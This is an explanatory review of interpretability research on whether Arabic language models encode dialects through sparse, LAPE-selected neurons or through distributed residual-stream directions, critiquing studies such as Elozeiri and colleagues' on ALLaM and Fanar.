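# Sparse neurons and distributed directions as encodings of dialect in large language models

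## Language varieties, neurons and directions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time, and many of them can write the same message in more than one variety of a language. Linguists use the term "language variety" for both standards and dialects. Egyptian Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written standard of the Arab world, are two varieties of Arabic. African American English is a rule-governed variety of English, as is Standard American English. Something inside a model must differ when it writes one variety instead of another. The difference might be the activity of a small set of artificial neurons that respond to Egyptian Arabic and little else, or it might be a shift spread across much of the model's internal activity, which researchers describe as a direction in a space with many dimensions.

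How models encode dialect matters in practice because Arabic models often answer in the wrong variety. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) directly compares sparse neurons and distributed directions in two Arabic models. In one example, a user asks in Egyptian Arabic for a rephrasing of a sentence about television programmes that describe procedures the viewers will never use. ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview, a model built mainly for Arabic, rephrased it in Modern Standard Arabic, although the user had not asked for that. It replaced the Egyptian *mish ha-* ("won't") with the standard *lan*, and *ba'd kida* ("afterwards") with *lahiqan*.

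Other models behave like ALLaM. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries and found that most failures were answers in MSA rather than in another dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic. Yet the models translated dialect into English better than English into dialect, and when they did write dialect, native speakers judged it no less fluent. The raw version of Command-R+ also kept to the user's dialect better than the version trained further to follow instructions, though partly because it repeated its prompt. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models have more knowledge of dialect than their answers show. If so, it makes sense to ask where that knowledge is stored inside the model and in what form.

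### Why dialects are harder to isolate than languages

A unit could separate Arabic from English by alphabet alone. MSA and the dialects are harder to separate because they share a script and much of their vocabulary and morphology. *The MADAR Arabic Dialect Corpus and Lexicon* (Bouamor, Habash and colleagues, 2018) gives the sentence "This room is too small" in MSA and in the dialects of 25 cities. The Riyadh version, *al-ghurfa saghira jiddan*, is the MSA sentence without its word for "this". In writing, the Cairo version, *al-oda di saghira awi*, shares only the word for "small" with the MSA sentence. Differences in syntax are minor, and differences in word forms can be tiny. For example, "I will write" begins with *sa-* in MSA and *ha-* in Egyptian, and the rest of the verb is nearly the same.

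Arabic varieties share only part of their vocabulary. Across the whole corpus, Bouamor and colleagues found that the vocabularies of two varieties overlapped by 25.8% on average. The dialects of Amman and Jerusalem shared 54.4%, while the dialect of Sfax in Tunisia shared only about 12% with MSA. Spelling probably explains some of the mismatch, since the dialects have no standard orthography and the translators received no spelling rules. But Robinson and colleagues print two everyday sentences that have no word in common across MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian, and they cite a comparison that likens the distance between Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to that between Spanish and Romanian.

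A bigger problem is that the distances between varieties vary by degree, and one sentence can belong to several varieties at once. A short sentence may be equally good Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian. Robinson and colleagues report that when researchers rechecked the supposed mistakes of a program that assigned a single country to each sentence, 66% turned out not to be mistakes. A neuron that fires for both Syrian and Jordanian text may therefore be responding correctly to a feature they share, and a search for neurons that fire for only one dialect would miss it.

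Dialectal text is also scarce and comes from inconsistent sources. MSA dominates the text from which Arabic models learn, and the human-labelled examples that developers use in later training are typically MSA as well.

### Neurons and the residual stream

ALLaM and Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, the two models in the direct comparison, are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, 32 in ALLaM and 42 in Fanar. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

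The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the block's output as a sum with one term for each neuron:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector that enters the block, and kᵢ is the pattern neuron i responds to. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the two match. Applying the nonlinear function f to this product gives a single number, mᵢ, called the neuron's activation. The neuron's output vector, vᵢ, is what it adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. Training fixes kᵢ and vᵢ, while mᵢ varies with the text.

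Each layer of the small GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 3,072 of these neurons, which add to a residual stream of only 768 numbers. The counts and percentages that Elozeiri and colleagues report for their selected neurons imply totals of about 350,000 neurons in ALLaM and 600,000 in Fanar.

A single output vector can promote tokens that share a recognizable concept. Geva and colleagues listed the 30 tokens that each of a sample of vectors promoted most strongly and had annotators look for common themes. In GPT-2, the annotators could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector, for example, promoted "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Turning up ten vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. A few neurons can therefore noticeably change at least one property of text, and it is reasonable to hope that the same might work for dialect.

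### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, one or a few units represent a thing by being active when it is present and quiet when it is not. In a distributed code, the thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists have argued over the two for decades. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at one particular angle, which suggests a local code, but many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once, which suggests a distributed one.

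The standard account of distributed codes in artificial networks is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a network represents each feature, meaning some property of its input, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has neurons. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference is low if each feature is rare, because few are then active together.

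Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy model, a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. In such a network, a single neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The experiment used synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks.

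*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may get cleaner directions of their own. If this applies to Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) would have a fairly clean representation, and the dialects would share neurons with other features. This is a guess, since dialects differ in many ways from the features in the toy models, but it is a reason not to expect one dedicated neuron for each dialect.

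Even if features are directions, individual neurons are worth studying in the feed-forward block. The function f acts on each neuron there separately, so features may tend to align with the neuron axes during training. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no comparable step. In principle, one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and have the same model as before. For that reason, "neuron" here means a hidden unit of the feed-forward block, not a coordinate of the residual stream. Those coordinates may not be wholly arbitrary in practice. When de Varda and colleagues matched residual-stream coordinates between independently trained models, the average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

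### A neuron also writes along a direction

Every neuron has an output vector, which is a direction in the residual stream, and increasing the neuron's activation pushes the stream along that direction. Neurons and directions are therefore not rival kinds of thing. The dispute is over how many neurons it takes to produce the shift from MSA to a dialect, and whether those neurons are selective for the dialect or also active in other contexts.

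A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates and four neurons add to it.

| Neuron | Output vector | Activation on MSA text | Activation on Egyptian text | Change it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | 7 | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 5 | 7 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 7 | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

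The average difference between Egyptian and MSA text is the sum of the last column, (2, 2, 2, 2). Researchers use this kind of difference, taken over many matched sentences, as a dialect direction. A score such as LAPE, which favours neurons that fire mainly on a few varieties, would identify only A as a dialect neuron, since the other three fire on everything. But A accounts for just a quarter of the direction's squared length (4 out of 16). Doubling its activation on Egyptian text increases the first coordinate and leaves the other three unchanged. Doubling B, C and D would change those three coordinates, but it would also add 5 to each of them on MSA text, whatever its topic.

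If A instead has the output vector (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other three neurons do not react to dialect, the difference between Egyptian and MSA text is still (2, 2, 2, 2), but one selective neuron produces all of it. So a direction that has nonzero components in every coordinate of the residual stream is not evidence that many neurons produce it. Determining how many do requires examining the neurons themselves.

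In the example, scaling neuron A has no effect on MSA text, because its activation there is 0, but adding (2, 2, 2, 2) to the residual stream has an effect whatever the neurons' activations are. In real models, activations are seldom exactly zero and the output vectors are not at right angles. Attention also contributes to the residual stream, so part of a dialect direction may not come from that layer's neurons.

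### Decoding, localization and causation

Evidence about dialects in language models tends to support one of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that an observer can decode the variety from the activations, telling whether the text is Egyptian or standard. All four neurons in the table support this claim, since each is more active on Egyptian text. This does not show that the model uses the difference, which could be a by-product that has no effect on later layers.

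Localization is the stronger claim that a few units carry most of the difference and little else. This is true of A in the second version of the example. In the first version, A is selective but carries only a quarter of the difference, so a list of selective neurons is not enough to show localization unless we also measure how much of the difference they carry. Changing even a well-localized group of neurons may have no effect, for instance if other neurons perform the same function and compensate.

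Researchers test whether a neuron or direction matters by silencing or amplifying the neuron, or adding the direction to the residual stream, and seeing how the text changes. An intervention on a direction can work perfectly without showing which neurons normally produce that direction. Making a half-dialectal answer more dialectal is also easier than getting dialect out of a model that has just read a prompt in MSA, and Elozeiri and colleagues test both. Interfering heavily enough with any network will change its output, so the intervention has to move the text towards the right dialect and keep it worth reading. Measuring this is a large part of the problem.

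### The shared measuring tools

A fair comparison of varieties needs the same content in each. Otherwise, a supposed dialect direction might only reflect a difference in topic, such as football in the Egyptian text and law in the MSA text. Bouamor and colleagues' MADAR corpus provides such matched text. Native speakers from 25 cities translated 2,000 tourist phrases into their own dialects, and those from Doha, Beirut, Cairo, Tunis and Rabat translated 10,000 more. They worked from English or French because an MSA source might have influenced their word choice. The sentences average 6.5 words, so the corpus is a good record of simple requests, such as asking for a bigger room, but not of arguments or stories. Elozeiri and colleagues use it both to find dialect neurons and to compute dialect directions, with 12,000 sentence pairs each for Cairo, Rabat, Beirut and Doha and 2,000 each for Riyadh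 and Aleppo.

Elozeiri and colleagues took their test prompts from AL-QASIDA, the benchmark of Robinson and colleagues. Each prompt puts a sentence from travel phrases, wiki text, tweets or song lyrics into one of eight instruction templates, which native speakers translated into the dialects. The request to rephrase the sentence about television is one of these prompts. Elozeiri and colleagues left out the tweets, which they could not redistribute, and kept 300 prompts per dialect. The benchmark has no Lebanese or Qatari prompts, so they tested the Beirut neurons and directions on Syrian prompts and the Doha ones on Saudi prompts. The travel phrases, like the extraction data, come from MADAR, but a check found no sentence in both the extraction data and the test.

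AL-QASIDA also comes with an automatic score, ADI2, which multiplies the outputs of two classifiers:

ADI2 = P(the text is dialectal) × P(the text is in the target dialect)

The first classifier rates a text from 0 (pure MSA) to 1 (fully dialectal), whatever the dialect, and ADI2 uses this rating as a probability. The second gives the probability of each country's variety but does not distinguish dialect from MSA, so ADI2 multiplies the two values. An answer that gets 0.8 for dialectness and 0.6 for Egypt has an ADI2 of 0.48. Macro-ADI2 adds up the probabilities within a region before multiplying. If the same answer also gets 0.2 for Sudan, which is in the same region as Egypt, its macro-ADI2 is 0.64. On the Egyptian prompts, with no intervention, ALLaM averaged 0.306 and Fanar 0.018.

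ADI2 does not measure whether an answer makes sense, so Elozeiri and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 5 on dialect authenticity, coherence, Arabic fluency and MSA formality. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated all the outputs, and eight human annotators, two for each of four dialects, rated 7,200 of them. An authenticity of 1 means that the text is not in the target dialect, 3 means a mixture, and 5 means natural dialect. MSA formality ranges from very colloquial at 1 to very formal at 5, so lower is better. The overall average covers only the first three ratings, so it can be fairly high even when the text is not in dialect. Without intervention, the human annotators gave Fanar's answers to Egyptian prompts 4.81 for fluency, 4.65 for coherence and 1.06 for authenticity, an average of 3.51, although the answers' MSA formality was 4.95.

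## What counts as a dialect neuron

To test whether a few neurons encode Egyptian Arabic, researchers need a rule for choosing the neurons. A neuron that responds to dialect in a way the rule does not detect is left out of the experiments. Elozeiri and colleagues took their rule from work on whole languages.

Others had already studied neurons in Arabic models. *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models* (Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compared several encoders, models that turn text into vectors rather than writing answers, on five linguistic tasks. A related study of three tasks, *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022), found that the most useful neurons for a task were scattered across the network, although some layers contributed more of them. Some of these neurons had several unrelated roles, while others had one very specialized role. Models trained on Modern Standard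 Arabic missed the nuances of the dialects, despite the large overlap between the two. Both studies looked for neurons that help with a linguistic task, whereas researchers look for dialect neurons by comparing how each neuron responds to different varieties.

### How the LAPE score works

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) devised the score that Elozeiri and colleagues use, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They computed it for seven languages, including English, Chinese and French, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. Elozeiri and colleagues computed it for seven varieties of Arabic: MSA and the dialects of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut, Aleppo, Doha and Riyadh.

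The first step is to run the model on text in each variety and count how often each neuron fires. A neuron fires on a token if its activation is above zero. Its firing rate for variety k, written pₖ, is the share of that variety's tokens on which it fires. In LLaMA and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and Tang and colleagues use only the first, called the gate, to decide whether the neuron fires.

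The next step divides each firing rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all n varieties, so that the results add up to 1:

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

The score is 0 if the neuron fires for only one variety and reaches its maximum, ln n, if the neuron fires equally often for all n varieties.

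Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Egyptian tokens, 5% of Moroccan tokens and 5% of MSA tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.70, gives shares of 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071, and the entropy is about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A second neuron fires on 60%, 55% and 50% of the same tokens. Its shares are 0.364, 0.333 and 0.303, and its entropy is about 1.10 nats, almost the maximum for three varieties. Both neurons are equally active on Egyptian text, but only the first is selective for it.

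Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron that fires on one Egyptian token in a thousand and never on anything else also gets a perfect score of 0, though it can hardly account for much of the dialect. The method therefore has two thresholds. Elozeiri and colleagues kept a neuron if its firing rate was in the top 5% for at least one variety and its LAPE score was in the lowest 1% of all neurons. Tang and colleagues had used equivalent thresholds. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they studied, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language to pass the firing-rate threshold.

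Tang and colleagues' rule assigns a neuron to every language for which its firing rate passes that threshold. One neuron can therefore appear on several languages' lists, as many of the Arabic neurons do.

### The neurons in ALLaM and Fanar

The Arabic lists range from 677 neurons for Riyadh in ALLaM to 3,604 for Rabat in Fanar. The percentages are shares of all feed-forward neurons in the model.

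| Dialect | Neurons in ALLaM | Neurons in Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| Rabat | 2,026 (0.58%) | 3,604 (0.60%) |
| Cairo | 1,241 (0.35%) | 3,154 (0.52%) |
| Beirut | 1,053 (0.30%) | 3,054 (0.51%) |
| Doha | 891 (0.25%) | 2,391 (0.40%) |
| Aleppo | 804 (0.23%) | 2,537 (0.42%) |
| Riyadh | 677 (0.19%) | 1,970 (0.33%) |

Elozeiri and colleagues emphasize that the dialect neurons make up less than 1% of the total, but this is because the rule never selects more than the lowest 1% of scores. Any set of scores has a lowest 1%, so the counts are not evidence that the model has strongly selective neurons. Better evidence would be the pattern of the lists, or how the text changes when researchers amplify the listed neurons.

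The firing rates were measured on much less text than in the work on languages. The MADAR sentences contain about 78,000 words for Cairo and about 13,000 each for Riyadh and Aleppo. The amount of text does not seem to determine how long the lists are, since Doha has six times as many sentences as Aleppo but a list of similar length.

Most of the neurons are near the end of the network. In ALLaM, 69.5% of the entries on the lists are in layers 29–31 (three of 32 layers). In Fanar, 50.6% are in layers 37–41 (five of 42), with a smaller group in the middle. Elozeiri and colleagues infer that dialect emerges in the layers that turn the model's internal representations into a choice of the next token, and that the models do not encode it mainly through early surface cues such as spelling.

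The first half of this inference is doubtful, because whole languages show the same pattern. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the language neurons were concentrated in layers 17–28, with few in layers 0–15. Chinese and Tibetan had the most concentrated late-layer neurons, although their scripts alone would distinguish them from the other languages, so the late position of the dialect neurons cannot show that spelling matters little.

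Older models also have a large group of language neurons in their early layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggest that the bottom layers convert each language into a shared representation and the top layers convert the result back into words. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) proposes that newer models lack the early group because instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, merges the handling of input languages into the shared representation. ALLaM and Fanar fit this explanation, since both are instruction-tuned. But the Llama-3.1-8B that Gurgurov and colleagues tested is not, and its neurons are also in late layers, so instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

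### Overlap between the lists

Elozeiri and colleagues compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 1,000 neurons that share 571 have an overlap of 0.40. The overlap between pairs of dialects averaged 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, while the overlap between MSA and the dialects averaged only 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar. Neighbouring dialects, such as those of Aleppo and Beirut or of Doha and Riyadh, shared the most neurons. This is some evidence that the lists reflect real properties of the dialects, since random lists would not overlap more for neighbouring dialects.

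The list lengths also show how much the dialects' neurons overlap. The six Fanar lists total 16,710 entries, but the 1% limit allows at most about 6,000 different neurons, so the average neuron must be on at least 2.8 lists. The corresponding minimum for ALLaM is 1.9. In LLaMA-2 70B, where Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 neurons for seven languages, the average is 1.5.

It is tempting to conclude that dialects, unlike languages, share their neurons. But most of those seven languages are not closely related, and the picture changes with languages that are. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which are 76.3% of the Swedish neurons and 74.7% of the Danish ones. This implies lists of about 380 and 388 neurons, and therefore

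Jaccard overlap = 290 / (380 + 388 − 290) = 290 / 478 ≈ 0.61

Dutch and Afrikaans share 250 neurons, which make up 76.5% of the Dutch list and 59.0% of the Afrikaans list. The lists therefore have about 327 and 424 neurons, and their overlap is 250 / 501, or about 0.50. The appendix of *Language Arithmetics* gives longer lists for all four languages, which would lower this overlap to 0.44 and the other pair's to 0.52. With either set of lists, both overlaps are about as high as the averages for Arabic dialects.

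The comparison is rough because it sets two pairs of closely related languages against an average that includes distant dialects, such as those of Rabat and Riyadh, and because the models differ. A fairer comparison might well show more sharing among dialects. But high overlap alone does not distinguish dialects from languages, since Swedish and Danish also have it.

The low overlap with MSA may also partly reflect the length of its neuron list. Jaccard overlap cannot exceed the shorter list's length divided by the longer's, and languages that dominate a model's training data tend to have short lists. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, and suspect that a dominant language needs fewer specialized neurons. MSA dominates Arabic training text, so its list may be short for the same reason. If ALLaM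 had 120 MSA neurons and all of them were also on Cairo's list of 1,241, the overlap would still be only 0.10. Elozeiri and colleagues do not give the number of MSA neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to list length.

They also argue that the separation from MSA shows the selected neurons do not simply detect Arabic. But a neuron that fires equally for all kinds of Arabic has the highest possible LAPE score, so the selection rule would normally have removed it before anyone compared the lists.

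*Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) found that similar languages do not always share more neurons. It tested BLOOMZ-7B on the same prompts in ten languages. On factual-knowledge prompts, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers, even though German is related to French and not to Chinese.

Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts its answer, and sorted the neurons separately for each prompt. LAPE averages over every token in a corpus, so it gives more weight to spelling, common words and grammar, which related languages often share. The language of the question may matter less when a model retrieves a fact.

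Their study also raises a problem for labels such as "German neuron" or "dialect neuron". They sorted neurons into four types by whether each was active in all ten languages, several, one or none. Almost no neuron kept the same type across all of a task's prompts. A dialect neuron is therefore one that fires more often for a dialect, but it may well be silent in a given Egyptian sentence or active in an MSA one.

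### A neuron shared by every dialect

Elozeiri and colleagues want to move a model from MSA to dialect. A neuron that fires for all six dialects and never for MSA would seem ideal for this, but LAPE gives it a poor score because its firing is spread evenly over six of the seven varieties. The scores below are calculated from the formula, not measured in a model.

| When the neuron fires | LAPE |
|---|---|
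| Only on the Cairo dialect | 0 |
| Only on MSA | 0 |
| Equally on Aleppo and Beirut, never elsewhere | 0.69 |
| Equally on all six dialects, never on MSA | 1.79 |
| On 60% of tokens in each dialect and 30% in MSA | 1.93 |
| Equally on all seven varieties | 1.95 |

The neuron that fires for all six dialects has 92% of the maximum score, although it separates dialect from MSA perfectly. A neuron that fires only for MSA makes the same separation and scores 0. LAPE selects low-scoring neurons, which fire for few varieties, so it misses a neuron that separates one variety from the other six unless the neuron fires only for that one variety.

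Whether the rule discards such a neuron depends on the cutoff for the lowest 1%, which Elozeiri and colleagues do not report. If nearly all neurons score close to 1.95, as they might for varieties that have so much in common, a neuron scoring 1.79 could pass. The Fanar neurons are on 2.8 lists or more on average, so some widely shared neurons do pass. A neuron that is twice as active on dialect as on MSA is more likely to be discarded, since its score of 1.93 barely differs from that of a neuron with no preference.

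Pooling the six dialects into one class and comparing it with MSA would solve the problem, because the neuron that never fires on MSA would then score 0. But it would be a neuron for dialect in general and would not distinguish Egyptian from Moroccan. Steering a model towards Egyptian Arabic may well require both general dialect neurons and neurons specific to Egyptian.

Another limitation of LAPE is that it counts only whether a neuron fires, not how strongly. It would miss neurons B, C and D in the earlier invented example, which fire on all text but more strongly on Egyptian.

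*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that can detect such differences. It records the full range of a neuron's activations for each language, including the negative values that LAPE treats as silence, and measures how far the distributions for each pair of languages overlap. The measure is the area that the two curves share:

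overlap = ∫ min(p(v), p′(v)) dv

Here p(v) and p′(v) are the densities of the activation value v in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then divides the languages into the two groups that the neuron separates best, and keeps the neuron if every pair of languages from opposite groups has a low overlap. A neuron can therefore belong to one language or to a group of languages.

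Some languages depend partly on neurons that they share with others. Among the neurons that the method associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% belonged to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese together. Silencing the 232 neurons associated with that pair made the model worse at both languages, whereas silencing the neurons that LAPE assigned to Chinese affected Chinese much less. A search that favours neurons for a single language can therefore miss much of what a model uses for a language with a close partner. The same could happen with Arabic dialects, each of which has several close partners.

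The experiments covered seven languages, none of them Arabic. For the Arabic varieties, the method would probably keep the neuron that fires for all six dialects, because that neuron separates them cleanly from MSA. But the method labels each neuron after the smaller group, here MSA, so it would call this one an MSA neuron. Silencing the "MSA neurons" to get more dialect would therefore silence one of the model's best dialect neurons.

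### Dialect neurons and culture neurons

A neuron might also fire on Egyptian text because the text is about Egypt. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate responses to language from responses to culture for English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They found language neurons by running LAPE on Wikipedia text, then computed the same entropy over texts chosen for their cultural content, such as proverbs, survey statements about values, and literature, to find culture neurons. After they removed the language neurons from this second set, an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons remained across four models, mostly in the upper layers.

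Some of the remaining neurons, which Namazifard and Galke call "pure" culture neurons, may be dialect neurons. The study's cultural texts include collections of dialect, slang, and formal and informal writing. A neuron that responds to a German dialect may not fire much on German Wikipedia, which is in standard German. It would then be missing from the list of German language neurons, so the subtraction would leave it among the culture neurons.

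They also found no neuron that all the cultures shared, which they take to mean that models represent cultures in highly specific ways. This result is unsurprising given the entropy score. Like a neuron that fires equally for every variety of Arabic, a neuron that fires equally for all six cultures has the maximum score, so a rule that keeps the lowest 1% would almost certainly reject it.

This confusion is less likely to affect the Arabic lists, because the MADAR sentences have the same content in every variety. To separate dialect neurons from culture neurons more directly, researchers could compare a neuron's activity on Egyptian Arabic text about hotel rooms with its activity on MSA text about Egyptian food. A dialect neuron should respond to the first and a culture neuron to the second.

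Matching the content does not separate dialect from informality. A neuron that responds to any casual language could fire on all six dialects but not on MSA. Comparing formal and informal text within a single dialect would help to identify such neurons.

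## What counts as a dialect direction

A dialect direction covers every coordinate of the residual stream and records how far each one shifts, so it includes many changes that LAPE misses. But it also includes any other consistent difference between the two sets of texts, even one unrelated to dialect.

### Averaging over matched sentences

Elozeiri and colleagues compute a separate direction for each dialect at each layer. They run the model on a dialect sentence and average the residual-stream vectors over its tokens, which gives one vector for the sentence. They do the same for the MSA version and subtract the result. The direction is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

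v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(dᵢ) − h(mᵢ)]

Here dᵢ is the dialect version of sentence i, mᵢ is the MSA version, and h is the average vector at the chosen layer. The result equals the average of the dialect vectors minus the average of the MSA vectors, so the method is called the difference of means.

Because the sentences are matched, the subtraction cancels most of their content. It also removes whatever all activations share, which is a lot. Activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that in six representative models, the cosine similarity of two randomly chosen activation vectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.99, where 1 means that they point the same way.

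Chat models receive a conversation divided into user and assistant turns. Elozeiri and colleagues put each sentence in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, because they later add the direction while the model is writing its answer. The model's activations on Egyptian text in the user's turn reflect how it encodes input, and may differ from its activations when it writes Egyptian. They also cite earlier work on personality traits, in which directions taken from response tokens steered models better than those taken from prompts.

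They say the direction therefore reflects the dialect the model generates. This is a little too strong, since human translators wrote the sentences and the model only processed them. The direction describes the activations when an answer in dialect is already under way, and the activations that lead a model to start such an answer could be different.

The direction hardly depends on the number of sentence pairs used to compute it, at least for Cairo, the dialect Elozeiri and colleagues tested. They recomputed it from samples of 1,000 pairs upwards and compared each result with the direction from all 12,000. Even 1,000 pairs gave roughly the same direction. At the layers they later used for steering, the directions from 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000 pairs were almost identical. The directions varied more at the earliest layers.

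The smaller samples appear to be subsets of the 12,000 pairs, so some of the agreement is automatic. Comparing two samples with no sentences in common would be a stricter test. The directions for Riyadh and Aleppo are probably less precise than Cairo's because they come from only 2,000 pairs each. More importantly, stability shows only that chance differences between samples have averaged out. If all the sentences share a bias, such as the spelling habits of the translators, a larger sample will reproduce it more exactly.

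### Maps of ten cities

Elozeiri and colleagues also asked whether the dialects occupy distinct regions of activation space. In three Arabic models, ALLaM, Fanar and Jais-2, they averaged the layer 16 activations for each of ten cities' dialects. They then applied principal component analysis to the averages, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, then the next such axis at right angles to it, and so on.

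The first axis accounted for 56.9% of the variance in Fanar, 49.4% in Jais-2 and 42.8% in ALLaM. The maps appear to contain one point per city. Ten points have at most nine axes of variation, so an even spread would give each axis about 11%.

Cities that are close together in the Arab world are also close together on the maps. In all three models, Rabat is near Tunis, Beirut near Aleppo, and Riyadh near Jeddah, with the Levantine cities between the North African and Gulf ones. In Jais-2, the first axis runs from Riyadh to Rabat. ALLaM's points are more tightly packed. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a "latent geography" of Arabic rather than merely memorizing surface markers of dialect.

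But surface features alone can make dialects cluster by geography. *When Alignment Hurts* (Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues, 2025) grouped the varieties in MADAR by how many short character sequences their sentences shared. The dialects formed geographic clusters, with MSA well apart from them, even though no language model was used. Neighbouring dialects share words and spellings, so a model that represented only those would probably produce a similar map.

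The maps also show little about the dialect directions. Their axes describe how the ten dialects differ from one another, while a dialect direction describes how a dialect differs from MSA, which is not on the map. A difference from MSA that all ten dialects shared would move every point equally and leave the map unchanged.

### Individual tokens overlap

Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) report very different results in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*. They compared MSA and 25 dialects using individual tokens instead of averages over whole sentences, and found that the varieties overlap heavily. Their main experiments used 400 MADAR sentences per variety and two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM.

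Their method comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*. It reduces the activations to the principal components that account for 98% of their variance, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the tokens of each variety. It can then calculate how likely any token is to belong to each distribution.

Sallouh and colleagues use normalized mutual information to measure how well the clusters match the varieties. It is 0 if a token's cluster gives no information about its variety and 1 if the two match perfectly. The average was about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM, well below the values for distinct languages.

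An average of 0.1 can reflect clustering well above chance. If there are 26 clusters of equal size and misplaced tokens scatter evenly over the wrong ones, a score of 0.1 means that about 27% of tokens land in the right cluster, and a score of 0.2 means about 40%, compared with 3.8% for guessing. In practice, misplaced tokens tend to land in the clusters of nearby dialects, such as Rabat and Fes or Tunis and Sfax, so the same scores would correspond to fewer correct tokens.

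A second measure compares varieties two at a time. For a token x from a given dialect and a competing variety c, Sallouh and colleagues compute a likelihood ratio:

Λ(x, c) = P(own dialect | x) / P(c | x)

A ratio below 1 means the token looks more like the competitor than like its own dialect. This was true of about 30% of token-competitor pairs at nearly every layer. If tokens contained no information about dialect, the share would be around 50%.

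Sallouh and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that weights the coordinates of an activation vector, to identify the variety of a single token. It correctly classified 19–25% of unseen tokens in BLOOM and 14–21% in mGPT, compared with 3.84% for guessing. Accuracy varied by layer and was lowest in the middle layers. The activations therefore contain information about variety, although it is weak in any one token.

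The amount of overlap depends on the settings. Holmström and colleagues tested a measure from the same framework on ten languages and found that anisotropy distorts it. In the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, two components accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where the measure peaked, but most of the information about which language a token came from lay in the components that the method discards. Sallouh and colleagues guarded against this by keeping at least 200 components for mGPT and BLOOM. They also found that keeping more components generally raised the mutual information, so the values of 0.1 and 0.2 depend partly on how many were kept.

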